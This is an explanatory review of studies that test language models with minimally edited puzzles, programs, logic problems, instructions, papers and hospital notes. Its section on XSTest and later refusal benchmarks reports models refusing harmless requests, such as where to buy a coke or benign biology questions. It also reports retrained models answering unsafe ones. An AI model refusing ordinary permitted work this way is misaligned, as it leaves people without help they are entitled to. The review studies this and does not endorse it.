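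Worked examples helped about as much. Adding five other edited problems and their solutions to the prompt, which should have warned models to expect tricks, raised scores on the edited problems by an average of 10 points across nine of the leading models. Showing the original problem and its solution, along with the instruction to read literally, raised scores by 12.5 points and brought o1 to 49.4%, compared with 86.1% on the original problems.

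Charitable reading seems to matter most where the edited problem has no solution, as in 32 of the text problems. People rarely ask questions they know are unanswerable, so looking for another meaning is usually reasonable. Without help, no model recognised more than 15% of these problems as unsolvable. With the instruction and one example of an unsolvable problem, GPT-4.5 rose from 13.1% to 58.1%, which suggests that it could often detect the fault once the prompt showed that a problem might have one. DeepSeek-R1 rose only from 3.1% to 11.3%. These problems aren't the main reason for the low overall scores, because even without them o1 would have solved only about 34% of the edited text problems.

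Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also tried a stricter prompt, which instructed the models to read the problem twice, use no memorised solutions and not assume a "standard" interpretation. Although this prompt warned directly against the mistake, it prevented only a small share of the errors. The five open models gained between 4.7 and 10.1 points, and the commercial models about 10.

A human baseline would help show how reasonable the models' answers are. The abstract of *PHANTOM RECALL* states that models do significantly worse than people on the variants, but the paper's main results include no human score, and neither do those for RoR-Bench or the unpuzzles. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that brain-teasers often trick people too. Someone who knows the chameleon puzzle well might also answer "no" without checking the numbers. If people who know the originals missed a fifth of the edits, a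 model that missed a quarter would look quite ordinary. A score like GPT-4o's 19.6% on the unpuzzles would still be hard to excuse, because these questions are meant to have obvious answers.

The difference between the two explanations may not matter to a user. A model that treats the change as a mistake can state that assumption or answer both versions of the question, as a careful person would. The response that openly reinterpreted the ants' choice of direction gave the user a chance to object, but most of the wrong answers printed in these studies give no such warning.

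### Have newer models stopped making these mistakes?

The failures persisted in the strongest models of the first half of 2025, but models had been improving quickly. Accuracy on the full set of unpuzzles rose from 17.5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 62.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 19.6% for GPT-4o to 59.8% for o1 and 74.2% for o3. The gap between accuracy on the original puzzles and on the unpuzzles also shrank, because scores on the originals had much less room to rise. RoR-Bench shows less progress, but its newest models date from early 2025 and don't include o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

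The newest models in these tests are o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and the strongest models of 2026 may do much better. If the trend on the unpuzzles continued, little of the gap would remain. But o3 still missed two fifths of the Phantom Recall variants, and some reasoning models restate a changed condition correctly and then disregard it.

Malek's and Yan's teams have both published their edited puzzles online, so later training data may include them. High scores on those puzzles would therefore no longer be enough to show that models have stopped missing small changes. New edits of equally famous puzzles would avoid this, and they are easy to write, since changing a single digit was enough for the chameleon puzzle.

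## Do models notice small changes in code and formal logic?

Models that score equally well on the original items can differ in how well they notice small changes. In a 2026 test, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 both predicted the output of about 99% of short programs. When the programs received new inputs, Gemini 3 Pro's score stayed the same, but GPT-5.2's fell by almost 20 points. The two models ran with different default settings, which may explain part of the difference. On logic problems, small open models' scores fall little when an edit doesn't change the answer, but often fall much more when it does.

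Code and formal logic are well suited to tests that use edited items because a computer can work out the correct answer after each edit, so researchers don't need human annotators and there is little room for dispute. For code, the experimenter just runs the program on the changed input and records what it returns.

### One program, many inputs

Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, include this short program in one of their prompts:

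```
def f(n, p):
    return n[p]
```

The program takes a list *n* and a position *p*, and returns the item at that position. Python counts from zero, so the list [1, 2, 3] and position 2 give the output 3. If the position changes to 0, the output becomes 1. If it changes to 4, the list has no item there, so Python stops with the message "IndexError: list index out of range". A model that had only memorised the first output would get the other two wrong.

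The test's programs come from *CRUXEval* (2024), a benchmark of 800 Python functions. In the main task used here, the model reads a function and an input and predicts the output. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) explains that another language model wrote the functions and a filter removed those with complex arithmetic or many steps. The remaining functions are 3 to 13 lines long, and an undergraduate-level programmer could solve them mentally, according to *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The best open models of January 2024 still got only 44% right.

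Spiess and his co-authors used an algorithm to alter each input according to its data type. They ran each function on its new inputs, recorded the outputs, and put inputs that caused an error into a separate set. They kept the 684 functions that had ten different new inputs, which gave them 6,840 edited items.

Their main measure, the robust drop, is accuracy on the changed inputs minus accuracy on the originals. This is the accuracy gap with the sign reversed, so a negative number means the model did worse on the changed inputs. A second measure, program-level strict robustness, is the share of programs for which the model gets every output right. It resembles consistency, but its formula covers only the ten changed inputs, not the original.

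The table shows six of the 14 models. Scores are in per cent, and the robust drop is in points. Nemotron 14B is an open NVIDIA model trained to reason about code, and DeepSeek-R1 8B is a small model trained to imitate the full DeepSeek-R1.

| Model | Original inputs | Changed inputs | Robust drop | All ten right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.10 | 99.36 | +0.25 | 97.16 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.12 | 79.61 | −19.52 | 56.14 |
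| GPT-5 Nano | 96.78 | 96.61 | −0.18 | 82.75 |
| Nemotron 14B | 67.25 | 65.06 | −2.19 | 33.48 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 64.91 | 62.91 | −2.00 | 29.68 |
| Qwen2.5 14B Instruct | 47.21 | 47.84 | +0.63 | 21.11 |

Unlike the hard edits in *MATH-Perturb*, these new inputs evidently did not make the problems more difficult. The 11 open models lost only 1.1 points on average, and four of the 14 models did slightly better on the changed inputs. GPT-5.2's drop therefore needs another explanation. Its score on the originals did not predict the drop. That score matched Gemini 3 Pro's and was higher than that of GPT-5 Nano, a smaller and cheaper OpenAI model that beat GPT-5.2 by 17 points on the changed inputs.

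GPT-5.2's errors were concentrated in certain programs. It got all ten outputs right for 56% of programs, compared with the roughly 10% (0.796¹⁰) expected if its errors had been spread at random. In the other 300 programs, it got nearly half of the changed inputs wrong.

### Why did GPT-5.2 lose so much?

Spiess and colleagues leave the cause of GPT-5.2's drop to future research, but they suggest why GPT-5 Nano did better. It may be a compressed version of GPT-5, and compression can make a model less prone to overfitting (fitting its training examples too closely).

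Differences in reasoning effort offer a simpler explanation. The researchers ran the commercial models with their default settings, as many developers do. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* lists that model's default reasoning effort as "none", so it normally answers without working through the problem first. The default is medium for GPT-5 Nano, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 New Params and Tools*, and high for Gemini 3 Pro, according to Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide*. The three models' ranking on changed inputs matches the order of their default reasoning effort.

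OpenAI recommends asking GPT-5.2 without reasoning to outline its steps before it answers, but CRUXEval's prompt tells the model to output only the answer. GPT-5.2 therefore had no opportunity to write out the steps, and it probably wasn't refusing to trace the programs.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the same settings should also have lowered GPT-5.2's score on the original inputs. That score, 99.2%, looks odd beside its other results. It fell to 75.8% when the researchers renamed the variables in the original programs, and to 76.4% when they rewrote the code without changing what it did. With a longer prompt that asked for careful attention to data types and errors, GPT-5.2 scored 76.2% on the original inputs and 76.0% on the changed ones, so the drop almost disappeared.

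Contamination could explain some of this pattern. CRUXEval had been public for almost two years when OpenAI released GPT-5.2, so the model may have memorised the original outputs. But it should still have been able to give a memorised answer when the prompt was longer, because the program and its input were word for word the same. An unnoticed difference between the first run and the later ones, such as a higher reasoning effort, would fit all the results, though Spiess's team reports no such difference. Repeating every condition at the same reasoning effort would help to test this explanation. Until then, the 19.5-point drop is weak evidence that GPT-5.2 has trouble with changed inputs in particular.

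Output format is an unlikely cause. The grading program ignored differences in spacing and quotation marks, and it accepted a response with several answers if any one of them was correct. It also required the model to copy the input correctly, which may be harder for a scrambled string, but the same rule applied to Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Nano, whose scores barely fell.

The rewritten programs also lowered other models' scores. GPT-5 Nano fell from 97.2% to 87.9% and Nemotron 14B from 68.6% to 57.9%, much more than either lost on changed inputs. On CondaQA, by contrast, paraphrases lowered scores far less than edits that changed the answer. Rewriting a program may have a larger effect because it can add useless lines or replace a simple loop with a clumsier one, whereas a new input leaves the program unchanged. *CodeCrash* (2025) reports similar sensitivity in 2024 models on the reverse task,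 finding an input that produces a given output. One of its edits lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by 18 points, or by 14 when the model wrote out its reasoning.

### When the right answer is an error

Gemini 3 Pro did much worse when a changed input made the program fail. Python reports such a failure as an exception, whose name indicates what went wrong. Spiess and colleagues collected 834 such inputs. Gemini 3 Pro named the right exception for 48.6% of them, GPT-5 Nano for 72.0% and GPT-5.2 for 14.8%. Gemini 3 Pro nearly always identified a KeyError, which occurs when a program looks up an entry that doesn't exist. It identified only 28% of the TypeErrors, which often occur when a program applies an operation to the wrong kind of data.

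The low scores were largely due to the prompt, which asked for the function's output and did not mention exceptions, so a model that followed it literally had to make up a value. When the researchers added an instruction to report exceptions and an example (the short program above with position 4), Gemini 3 Pro's score rose to 98.2%, GPT-5 Nano's to 88.5% and GPT-5.2's to 80.6%. Gemini 3 Pro could evidently identify almost all of these exceptions but often did not report them unprompted.

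The prompt made a similar difference for GPT-4.5 on the edited puzzles that had no solution. The low scores still matter in practice, because a programmer who asks what a function returns may not know that it will crash, and so has no reason to mention exceptions.

### Swapping an operator in a logic problem

In logic, the answer often depends on a single operator, such as "and", "or" or "not". Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, translate each problem into symbols, have a program swap one operator, and use a solver to compute the answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rewrites the affected sentence in English. This last step is the least reliable, but human annotators accepted 89 of 90 sampled sentences.

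Some edits turn "or" into "and" or delete a "not". Others reverse a comparison, so that "to the right of" becomes "to the left of". Whether such an edit changes the answer depends on the question. Suppose the red book is the leftmost of three, and the blue book is to the right of the yellow one. The order is red, yellow, blue. Reversing the second clue makes it red, blue, yellow. The leftmost book is still red, but the rightmost is now yellow.

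Unlike a typing error or a new layout, reversing the clue changes the logic of the problem. But a model that overlooked the reversal would still name the leftmost book correctly, so only a question about one of the other two positions would show whether it had noticed.

The team used three sets of problems. FOLIO problems require deciding whether a conclusion follows from a list of statements, Logical Deduction problems are about the order of objects, and AR-LSAT contains puzzles from the American law school admission test. The seven models in the main tests are open and fairly small, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

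The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after a single edit. AR-LSAT is missing because only 22 of its problems allowed an edit that changed the answer. The scores before the edit differ between the two columns because the columns cover different problems.

| Problems | Model | Answer kept | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | Gemma 3 27B | 76.5 → 80.0 | 80.0 → 56.7 |
| FOLIO | Qwen3-4B | 88.2 → 88.1 | 94.0 → 71.3 |
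| Logical Deduction | Gemma 3 27B | 87.0 → 89.8 | 87.3 → 74.3 |
| Logical Deduction | Qwen3-4B | 97.6 → 96.9 | 95.5 → 95.2 |

On FOLIO, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 27B both lost about 23 points when the answer changed and had no measurable loss when it stayed the same. Despite being much smaller, Qwen3-4B followed the changes in Logical Deduction almost perfectly, so its losses on FOLIO can't come from a general inability to notice an edited operator.

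Thatikonda and colleagues also counted how often a model gave the old answer after an edit had made it wrong. Gemma 3 27B did so for 27.5% of the edited FOLIO items, roughly three fifths of its errors there. This is weak evidence that the model remembered the original problems, because FOLIO has only three possible answers and a random wrong guess would match the old one half the time. On Logical Deduction, the old answer made up about half of the same model's errors. This is stronger evidence, since some of these problems have seven objects to choose from. But the model may have missed the edit without remembering the original problem. Thatikonda's team acknowledges that the new problems may also be harder.

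### What a steady score can hide

In another test, the team edited the same problem up to five times in a row and kept only edits that didn't affect the answer. Accuracy barely changed. On AR-LSAT, Qwen3-4B scored 84.8% on the original problems and 83.5% after three edits.

This score is steady partly because of how the researchers calculated it. Only 26 of the 230 problems allowed a third edit, so they scored the other 204 using the model's answers to the original problems. Qwen3-4B lost three correct answers, but even if it had failed all 26, its score could have fallen by only about 11 points.

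The researchers also had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge the written reasoning for 24 AR-LSAT problems. After three edits, Qwen3-4B's reasoning supported its final answer in 15 cases, down from 21. Its correct answers fell from 21 to 18, so at least three of the 18 lacked adequate support in the judge's view.

However, the evidence for worsening reasoning is limited to one model and 24 problems. The decline was also uneven, with 18 supported answers after one edit and 20 after two. Gemma 3 27B's reasoning improved on the same problems, from 6 supported answers to 10. Thatikonda's team describes the judge's verdicts as estimates that need further checking.

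On FOLIO, Gemma 3 27B's accuracy rose from 81.2% to 82.1% after one edit, a difference of one problem. But 11 of the 68 edited problems changed between right and wrong. Six became right and five became wrong, so the changes almost cancelled out. Similarly, RoBERTa had only a one-point gap on CondaQA even though its answers were inconsistent.

Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs. The difficulty of the problems also seems to matter. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reasons by default, at most 0.8% of answers on Logical Deduction changed between right and wrong after one to three edits. On the harder AR-LSAT problems, 11.2% changed after one edit and 23.1% after three, although the last figure represents only six problems.

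## What do edited pairs show about multiple choice, refusals and expert judgement?

Models usually adapt when an edit changes the question or instruction, but they often miss a changed detail in a long document. In a 2025 test, twelve automatic reviewers did not judge research papers measurably more harshly after edits broke the papers' reasoning. Models that read full intensive-care notes moved their predictions in the right direction after only about two thirds of the changes to a patient's vital signs. Some models refuse harmless questions that contain an alarming word, while others answer both the harmless questions and their dangerous versions.

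Results for the newer uses of edited pairs, on refusals and reviews, are more open to dispute than results on logic problems. A solver can compute the right answer to an edited logic problem, but people have to decide what counts as a proper refusal or a fair review.

### Answering without the question

Language models can often beat random guessing on multiple-choice questions when they see only the answer options, much as the 2018 classifier labelled SNLI pairs from the hypothesis alone. Their ordinary scores might therefore depend on cues in the options. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested this with pairs of questions that share two options but have different right answers. In one pair, the right answer is "the sun" for the first question and "the rain" for the second. A model that ignored the questions would choose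 the same option both times and so fail every pair.

Plausible wrong options are hard to write, even for experts. Balepur and Rudinger instead searched for suitable pairs among 7,611 existing questions from six benchmarks of common sense. Their method has four steps:

1. Treat each question as a point in a graph.
2. Connect two questions if the right answer to each has the same meaning as a wrong option of the other. A program that compares meanings makes this judgement, so "rain" can match "rainfall".
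3. Choose as many connections as possible without using any question twice. Mathematicians call this a maximum matching.
4. For each connected pair, keep the two right answers as the only options.

The second step keeps the options plausible because the benchmark's writers had already used each question's correct answer as a wrong option in the other question of the pair. The search produced 820 questions in 410 pairs. Three PhD students compared a sample of these pairs with randomly paired questions, and all three found the options in the matched pairs significantly more plausible.

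The experiment covered twelve open models from six families, including Llama 2, Mixtral and Gemma, the newest of them from early 2024. On the original questions, the models that scored best with the full question also tended to score best with the options alone. If a model ranked high because it could answer from the options alone, it should have ranked lower on the matched pairs, but no model dropped far. Kendall's τ between the original and matched-pair rankings, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, was 0.88 with five worked examples in the prompt and 0.91 with ten. Of the 66 possible pairs of models, only about four swapped places with five examples and about three with ten.

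This null result matters because success on partial input proves only that a benchmark contains a shortcut. A model that can use the shortcut may still read the question when given one.

However, a ranking can't reveal a habit that all twelve models share to the same degree. Their accuracy can't reveal it either, because guessing is easier on the matched pairs, which have two options, than on the original questions, which have up to eight. Consistency over the 410 pairs would measure it more directly. The test is also coarser than most contrast sets, because the two questions in a pair can differ in every word. A model could pass by recognising the topic of each question, even if it couldn't detect a change to just one word.

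### Why refusals need both halves

Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, but a model that learns to refuse any request containing a word like "kill" will also refuse to help a programmer kill (stop) a Python process. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe questions of this kind for *XSTest*, 25 for each of ten types, such as figures of speech, video games and historical events. They then edited the questions as little as possible to make 200 clearly unsafe ones, for instance by replacing the Python process with a person. There are fewer unsafe questions because each one about discrimination or privacy is paired with two safe questions.

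A model can get a perfect score on the safe questions by answering everything, or on the unsafe ones by refusing everything, so neither score is informative alone. Subtracting the refusal rate on safe questions from the rate on unsafe ones gives both models zero. A model that refuses at random also gets about zero, however often it refuses, while a perfect model gets 100.

The table applies this subtraction to the 2023 results. Refusal rates are percentages and include partial refusals, in which a model objects but also answers. A system prompt is a standing instruction that precedes the user's message.

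| Model | Safe questions refused | Unsafe questions refused | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, original system prompt | 59.6 | 100.0 | 40.4 |
| Llama 2 70B, no system prompt | 29.6 | 100.0 | 70.4 |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 1.6 | 36.0 | 34.4 |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 18.8 | 96.5 | 77.7 |
| GPT-4 | 8.4 | 99.5 | 91.1 |

Mistral 7B without a system prompt performs best on safe questions but worst overall. Llama 2 with its original system prompt has nearly the opposite problem. When asked where to buy a can of coke, it called the request harmful and illegal.

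Röttger and colleagues attribute such refusals to "lexical overfitting", or excessive sensitivity to certain words and phrases. This explanation fits the can of coke example, but probably not every refusal. Asked how to kill someone in the game Call of Duty, Llama 2 replied that it could not give such instructions for a video game or for real life, so it evidently refused despite detecting the game context. Most of the requests GPT-4 refused were for private details of fictional characters, such as James Bond's social security number. Röttger's team points out that a developer may accept some needless refusals of fictional requests to stop people from disguising real requests as fiction.

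More recent results show the same trade-off. *PsychoSafe* (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, to give psychologically informed refusals. The trained model refused only 3.6% of XSTest's safe questions, fewer than the untrained version, which would look like an improvement if only safe questions were tested. But its refusals of unsafe questions fell from 59.0% to 17.0%, leaving a gap of just 13.4 points between its refusal rates for unsafe and safe questions. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), a model trained to give a fixed refusal turned down 9.2% of the safe questions and 76.0% of the unsafe ones, a gap of 66.8 points.

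These figures aren't strictly comparable with those of 2023, when people read every response. Röttger's team also had GPT-4 classify the responses. For Llama 2 without a system prompt, GPT-4 found refusals to only 73% of the unsafe questions, while human readers found refusals to all of them. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) describes a similar problem on another set of unsafe prompts. Anthropic's models often directed the user to sources of support without complying, and an automatic classifier counted this as engaging with the request. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* instructed its classifier to count polite redirections as refusals, which should reduce this error.

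For the commercial models of late 2025 and 2026, there is more evidence on needless refusals than on performance across both the safe and unsafe halves of XSTest. The test suite *aiXamine* (2025) includes all 450 XSTest questions. A later version, *aiXamine* (2026), places Gemini 3, Grok 3 and GPT-4o among the models that most readily answer harmless questions across four tests. A model that also answered unsafe questions would rank well on this measure. In *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025), which uses a newer set of safe and unsafe prompts, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.3 refused the fewest safe prompts, but they also refused only 81.3% and 83.8% of the unsafe ones. Qwen2-VL refused the most prompts of both kinds, including 90.9% of the unsafe ones.

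Some recent models still refuse harmless requests in specialised fields. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested biological research prompts and found that Claude Opus 4.7 refused benign ones 91.7% of the time. The test had only 12 benign prompts, each repeated five times. The refusals may also reflect a deliberately cautious policy on biology. Such a policy is a less convincing explanation for Amazon Nova Pro, which refused 0.6% of all the prompts in their standard framing and 86.7% in one alternative framing.

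### Ten versions of one instruction

Instructions are easier to grade than refusals if a program can check whether the response complies. IFEval, a 2023 benchmark, contains 541 prompts with such requirements. One asks for a blog post of at least 400 words about getting a good night's sleep. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, had a language model write nine variants of each prompt, three of each kind:

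- *Rephrasing.* The wording changes but the requirements stay the same.
- *Added instruction.* The prompt gains a further, compatible requirement, such as a blank line between paragraphs. The program still checks only the original requirements.
- *Changed requirement or task.* The blog post should now have around 450 words, for example. If a requirement has no adjustable part, such as an answer in JSON (a data format), the task changes instead.

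The result is IFEval++, with ten prompts per set. Its main score, reliable@10, is consistency over all ten.

The table gives scores, in per cent, for four of the 46 models. Each of the three middle columns gives consistency across the original prompt and three variants of one kind.

| Model | Original only | With rephrasings | With added instructions | With changed requirements or tasks | All ten |
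|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9 | 90.4 | 86.5 | 88.7 | 78.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 92.1 | 88.9 | 80.0 | 80.6 | 71.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.6 | 48.4 | 41.0 | 37.8 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0 | 41.4 | 33.3 | 34.2 | 22.2 |

GPT-5, the best model tested and one of the newest, scored 17.5 points lower on whole sets than on the original prompts. Dong and colleagues report this as a relative drop of 18.3%. Their headline figure of "up to 61.8%" is also a relative drop, for Qwen3-0.6B.

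Much of this drop may come from the size of the sets, as with CondaQA's sets of four. If failures were independent, 95.9% accuracy on individual items would leave 66% of sets fully correct, so the scores don't show that the variants were much harder than the originals.

As a control, Dong's team gave Llama-3.3-70B each original prompt ten times, with some randomness in its responses, and the model succeeded all ten times on 85.6% of prompts. Ordinary variation between runs could therefore explain about 6.5 points of its 21.1-point drop, and the variants would account for the other 14.6. This split is approximate because the main test used settings that minimise randomness.

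The size of the drop depended heavily on the kind of requirement. Across six strong models, the drop was largest for writing entirely in capital letters, from 79.7% to 38.7%. It was only 3.1 points for putting a title in double angle brackets. Tiny numerical changes also mattered for Qwen3-8B, a small model, which often met a limit of 600 words but missed one of 610. These failures probably come from chance differences in the length of the text, since a model can't have trouble with the number 610 as such.

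Faulty variants could also lower the scores, because one impossible prompt makes its whole set impossible. If 1% of the variants were impossible, about 9% of the sets would be too. Dong's team used another model, GPT-5-mini, to filter out faulty prompts. It caught 2,997 of 3,000 prompts that the team had deliberately made faulty, though accidental faults may be harder to detect.

### Faults in research papers

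Some researchers and conferences have begun to use language models to review papers. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, tested whether such reviewers notice when a paper's claims no longer follow from its results. They took 133 accepted papers on AI and language processing and had GPT-4o-mini make three kinds of damaging edit:

- *Finding.* The edited paper overstates or distorts its main claim, for instance by presenting a correlation as a cause.
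- *Conclusion.* The paper gains a claim that none of its experiments support. In one example, a reported gain of 5% in accuracy is joined by an invented gain of 7%.
- *Result.* A result becomes too weak for the conclusion that depends on it. In one paper, ChatGPT's consistency score falls from 0.907 to 0.807.

This gave 391 damaged versions. A second model made 540 harmless versions by changing American spelling to British, switching between active and passive sentences, adding small language errors or rearranging the layout. These were the controls, since any edit might slightly change a generated review.

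Dycke and Gurevych tested twelve reviewing systems, including general models with a simple prompt and systems built or trained for reviewing. The newest general models were GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, which are now old. They compared the review of each edited paper with the review of the original by the number of comments about soundness, the share of statements that were positive, and the overall score. A good reviewer should become more critical after a damaging edit than after a harmless one, but none of the twelve did so to a statistically significant degree on any of these measures.

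To check that the test could detect a reaction, Dycke and Gurevych built an artificial reviewer that was given the faults. It paraphrased an existing review, added a comment on the fault and lowered the score. They divided each system's extra reaction to damaging edits by the normal variation after harmless ones. The result was 1.70 for the artificial reviewer and at most 0.13 for the real systems. This rules out a consistent strong reaction in the real systems, but the test could still miss occasional detection, because no real reviewer would mention every fault.

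The averages could also hide opposite reactions. An invented gain of 7% makes a paper look better, so a system that accepted some false claims and caught others might show no net change. Three NLP researchers checked a sample and judged that 90.2% of the damaging edits harmed the paper's soundness, but they often disagreed about this. The experiment also didn't test human reviewers, many of whom might overlook one altered number in a table too.

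Harmless edits, by contrast, changed the reviews a great deal. Dycke and Gurevych compared the statements in reviews of the original papers with those in reviews of the harmlessly edited versions, and found an overlap of only 27% to 57%, depending on the system. These figures are approximate because a model matched the statements, with 78% accuracy in a human check. They still suggest that much of what an automatic reviewer writes depends on details that don't affect the paper's quality.

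Earlier studies had reported more success. In one, GPT-4o-mini found about 40% of the errors. Dycke and Gurevych think those errors were easier because a model could recognise many of them from memory, such as a wrong version of a well-known formula. A reviewer must compare two parts of the same paper to notice that a claim no longer matches a table. Their results can't show whether the systems failed to make this comparison or made it and left the fault out of the review. Asking each system directly whether the table supports the claim would help to tell which happened.

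### One vital sign in a hospital note

In medicine, changing one detail may only shift the probability of an outcome. *DeVisE* (Tagliabue, Boll and colleagues, 2025) took 1,001 admission notes from intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital and produced 166,731 edited copies, each with one vital sign or demographic detail changed. One edit, for example, raises the heart rate from 94 to 120 beats per minute. Eight models predicted whether the patient would die in hospital and how long the stay in intensive care would last.

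The researchers sorted each vital sign into ranges from very low to very high. Moving a value further from normal should raise the predicted risk of death and the expected length of stay, and moving it closer should lower them. In the full notes, averaged over the models, the predicted risk of death moved in the right direction for 67.1% of the edits and the expected length of stay for 65.2%, compared with at most 50% for random movement.

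The models did much better when the note contained only the patient's age, gender, ethnicity and vital signs. The predicted risk of death moved in the right direction for 87.9% of edits, and the predicted length of stay for 81.0%. The models could therefore usually tell a worse value from a better one, but often failed to take the change into account among the other details of a full note. A weaker reaction to a full note can be reasonable, since a fast heartbeat adds little to the prognosis of a patient with advanced cancer, but a change in the wrong direction is harder to justify.

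The newest models had no advantage on the full notes. On the risk of death, GPT-OSS-120B was right for 64.6% of the edits and GPT-4.1-mini for 62.9%, while Phi4-14B, a much smaller model, was right for 73.1%. But this measure ignores how far a prediction moves, and Phi4-14B's predictions barely moved. Phi4-14B also got only 28% of the actual outcomes right, whereas predicting survival for every patient would have been right for 93%.

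Accuracy is misleading here too. GPT-OSS-120B predicted 93% of outcomes correctly from the short notes, but a program that always predicted survival would have matched that score.

Some of the movements counted as wrong may be medically sensible. The scale treats a systolic blood pressure of 120 or more as high, and so worse than 110. But the average in these patients was 129, and low pressure is often the greater danger in intensive care. Tagliabue and colleagues acknowledge that equally extreme high and low values may have different effects. The scale's treatment of blood pressure matters for the overall scores because 44% of the vital-sign edits change a blood pressure reading.

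The demographic edits test for the opposite error. Age had the largest effect, as it should. Changing only gender or ethnicity had smaller average effects, but in some models it changed up to 23% of the predicted lengths of stay. Where the effects were significant, most models predicted longer stays for Black patients and shorter ones for women and for White and Asian patients. *DeVisE* has no paraphrase control, unlike an experiment that changed patients' gender in MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Some of the 23% may therefore be instability under any small edit, though instability alone would not produce the same group differences across models.

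### Missed changes and needless reactions

How prominent the change is may explain much of the difference between these tests. Results for Llama-3.3-70B allow a rough comparison. On IFEval++ pairs in which the edit changed the requirement or task, the model followed both prompts 89.6% of the time, only 2.5 points below its score on the originals alone. On CondaQA's scope edits, which change the passage, it got the original right and the edited version wrong in 16.0% of pairs. In the full hospital notes, its predicted risk of death moved in the wrong direction, or not at all, after 30.5% of edits. The three measures differ, so the exact figures matter less than their order. Comparing the short notes in *DeVisE* with the full notes gives better evidence, because both used the same kinds of models and edits and only the surrounding text differed.

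Models can miss important changes and still react to unimportant ones. The automatic reviewers missed faults in the reasoning but revised many of their comments after changes to spelling or layout. Llama-3.3-70B overreacted to changed vital signs even when the new value was as severe as the old one. In a test made only of damaging edits, this instability could look like attention to detail, which is why Dycke and Gurevych needed the versions with harmless edits.

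A single wrong refusal can involve both faults. A model that refuses to explain how to kill a Python process gives too much weight to "kill" and too little to "Python process". Making the model less sensitive to "kill" corrects only the first of these errors. The retrained Qwen model refused fewer safe questions, but it also answered most of the unsafe ones.

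## When does a drop show a shortcut, and when something else?

A lower score on edited items is evidence of a shortcut only if researchers can rule out other causes. The edit may have made the problem harder, as in *MATH-Perturb*, or the model may have treated the change as a mistake, as in some of the altered puzzles. The model may also be sensitive to any change in wording, lack a skill that only the edited items require, or give a reasonable answer that doesn't match the answer key. In a small set, the drop may be due to chance. Researchers can test each of these explanations with a different control, but most studies use only one or two.

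### Would any edit have changed the answer?

A model that changes its diagnosis when the patient's gender changes may be reacting to the edit itself rather than to gender. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, tested this possibility on 919 MedQA diagnosis questions in which gender was medically irrelevant. An 8-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of the questions when they swapped all the gendered words, and to 14.1% when they left gender alone and had GPT-5.2 paraphrase one sentence of each question. The difference is about seven questions. If the two kinds of edit had the same effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 27% of the time (*p* = 0.27).

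Each paraphrase was made to change about as much of the text as the gender swap, because larger edits change more answers. In another experiment, Llama-3.1-8B judged from 100 patient descriptions whether each patient could manage at home. It changed 6% of its answers when a paraphrase altered 5% of the text, and 14% when a paraphrase altered 60%. A control edit that is too small therefore makes the edit under test look more important than it is. When Yang and colleagues added expressive words such as "really" and "very", Llama-3.1-70B changed its answers 10 percentage points more often than when they added one irrelevant sentence. The difference was only 2 points when they compared the expressive words with a paraphrase of matching size.

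The result was different for the larger MedQA model, which had 70 billion parameters. It changed 7.4% of its answers after gender swaps and 6.0% after paraphrases, a difference of about 13 questions (*p* = 0.038). It changed fewer answers overall than the small model, but gender itself may have had a slight effect. The abstract gives only the small model's figures.

A control like this could be so strict that it hides real effects. To check, the team swapped the gender in the patient descriptions and asked, "Is this patient male?" The swap changes the correct answer, and the two Llama models changed their answers in 87% and 96% of cases, compared with about 3% and 0% after paraphrases. The method therefore detects large effects easily, but it could miss small ones, because 100 descriptions provide little statistical power and some paraphrases may have changed the medical meaning. For this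 reason, Yang's team treats a null result as a failure to distinguish the gender swap from a paraphrase, not as proof that gender has no effect.

Counting changed answers can miss an effect that shows up in the direction of the changes. Yang's team had Qwen3-32B classify 4,472 biographies as describing either a professor or a nurse. Swapping the gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. But swapping a biography to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 on average. General sensitivity to wording should raise the odds about as often as it lowers them, so a consistent shift in one direction points to gender.

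Running the same prompt twice is a weaker control than paraphrasing it. Yang's team tested four kinds of edit to patient descriptions. In 14 of 24 comparisons, the edit had a larger effect than a repeated run, but in 12 of those 14 it had no measurably larger effect than a paraphrase. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in emergency care, measured random variation by sending each of 500 cases to Gemini 3 Flash twice. It also replaced some names with others of the same gender and race, such as "Keisha" with "Aaliyah". This is a closer control for its main edit, which changes the patient's name along with the gender.

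Even a good model should usually change its answer in a contrast set, so researchers have to compare errors instead of changed answers. On CondaQA, Llama-3.3-70B got the original right and the edited version wrong about seven times as often with scope edits as with paraphrases. If paraphrases measure the model's general sensitivity to wording, this sensitivity accounts for about a seventh of such errors on scope edits. This estimate is rough because the two kinds of edit may differ in size.

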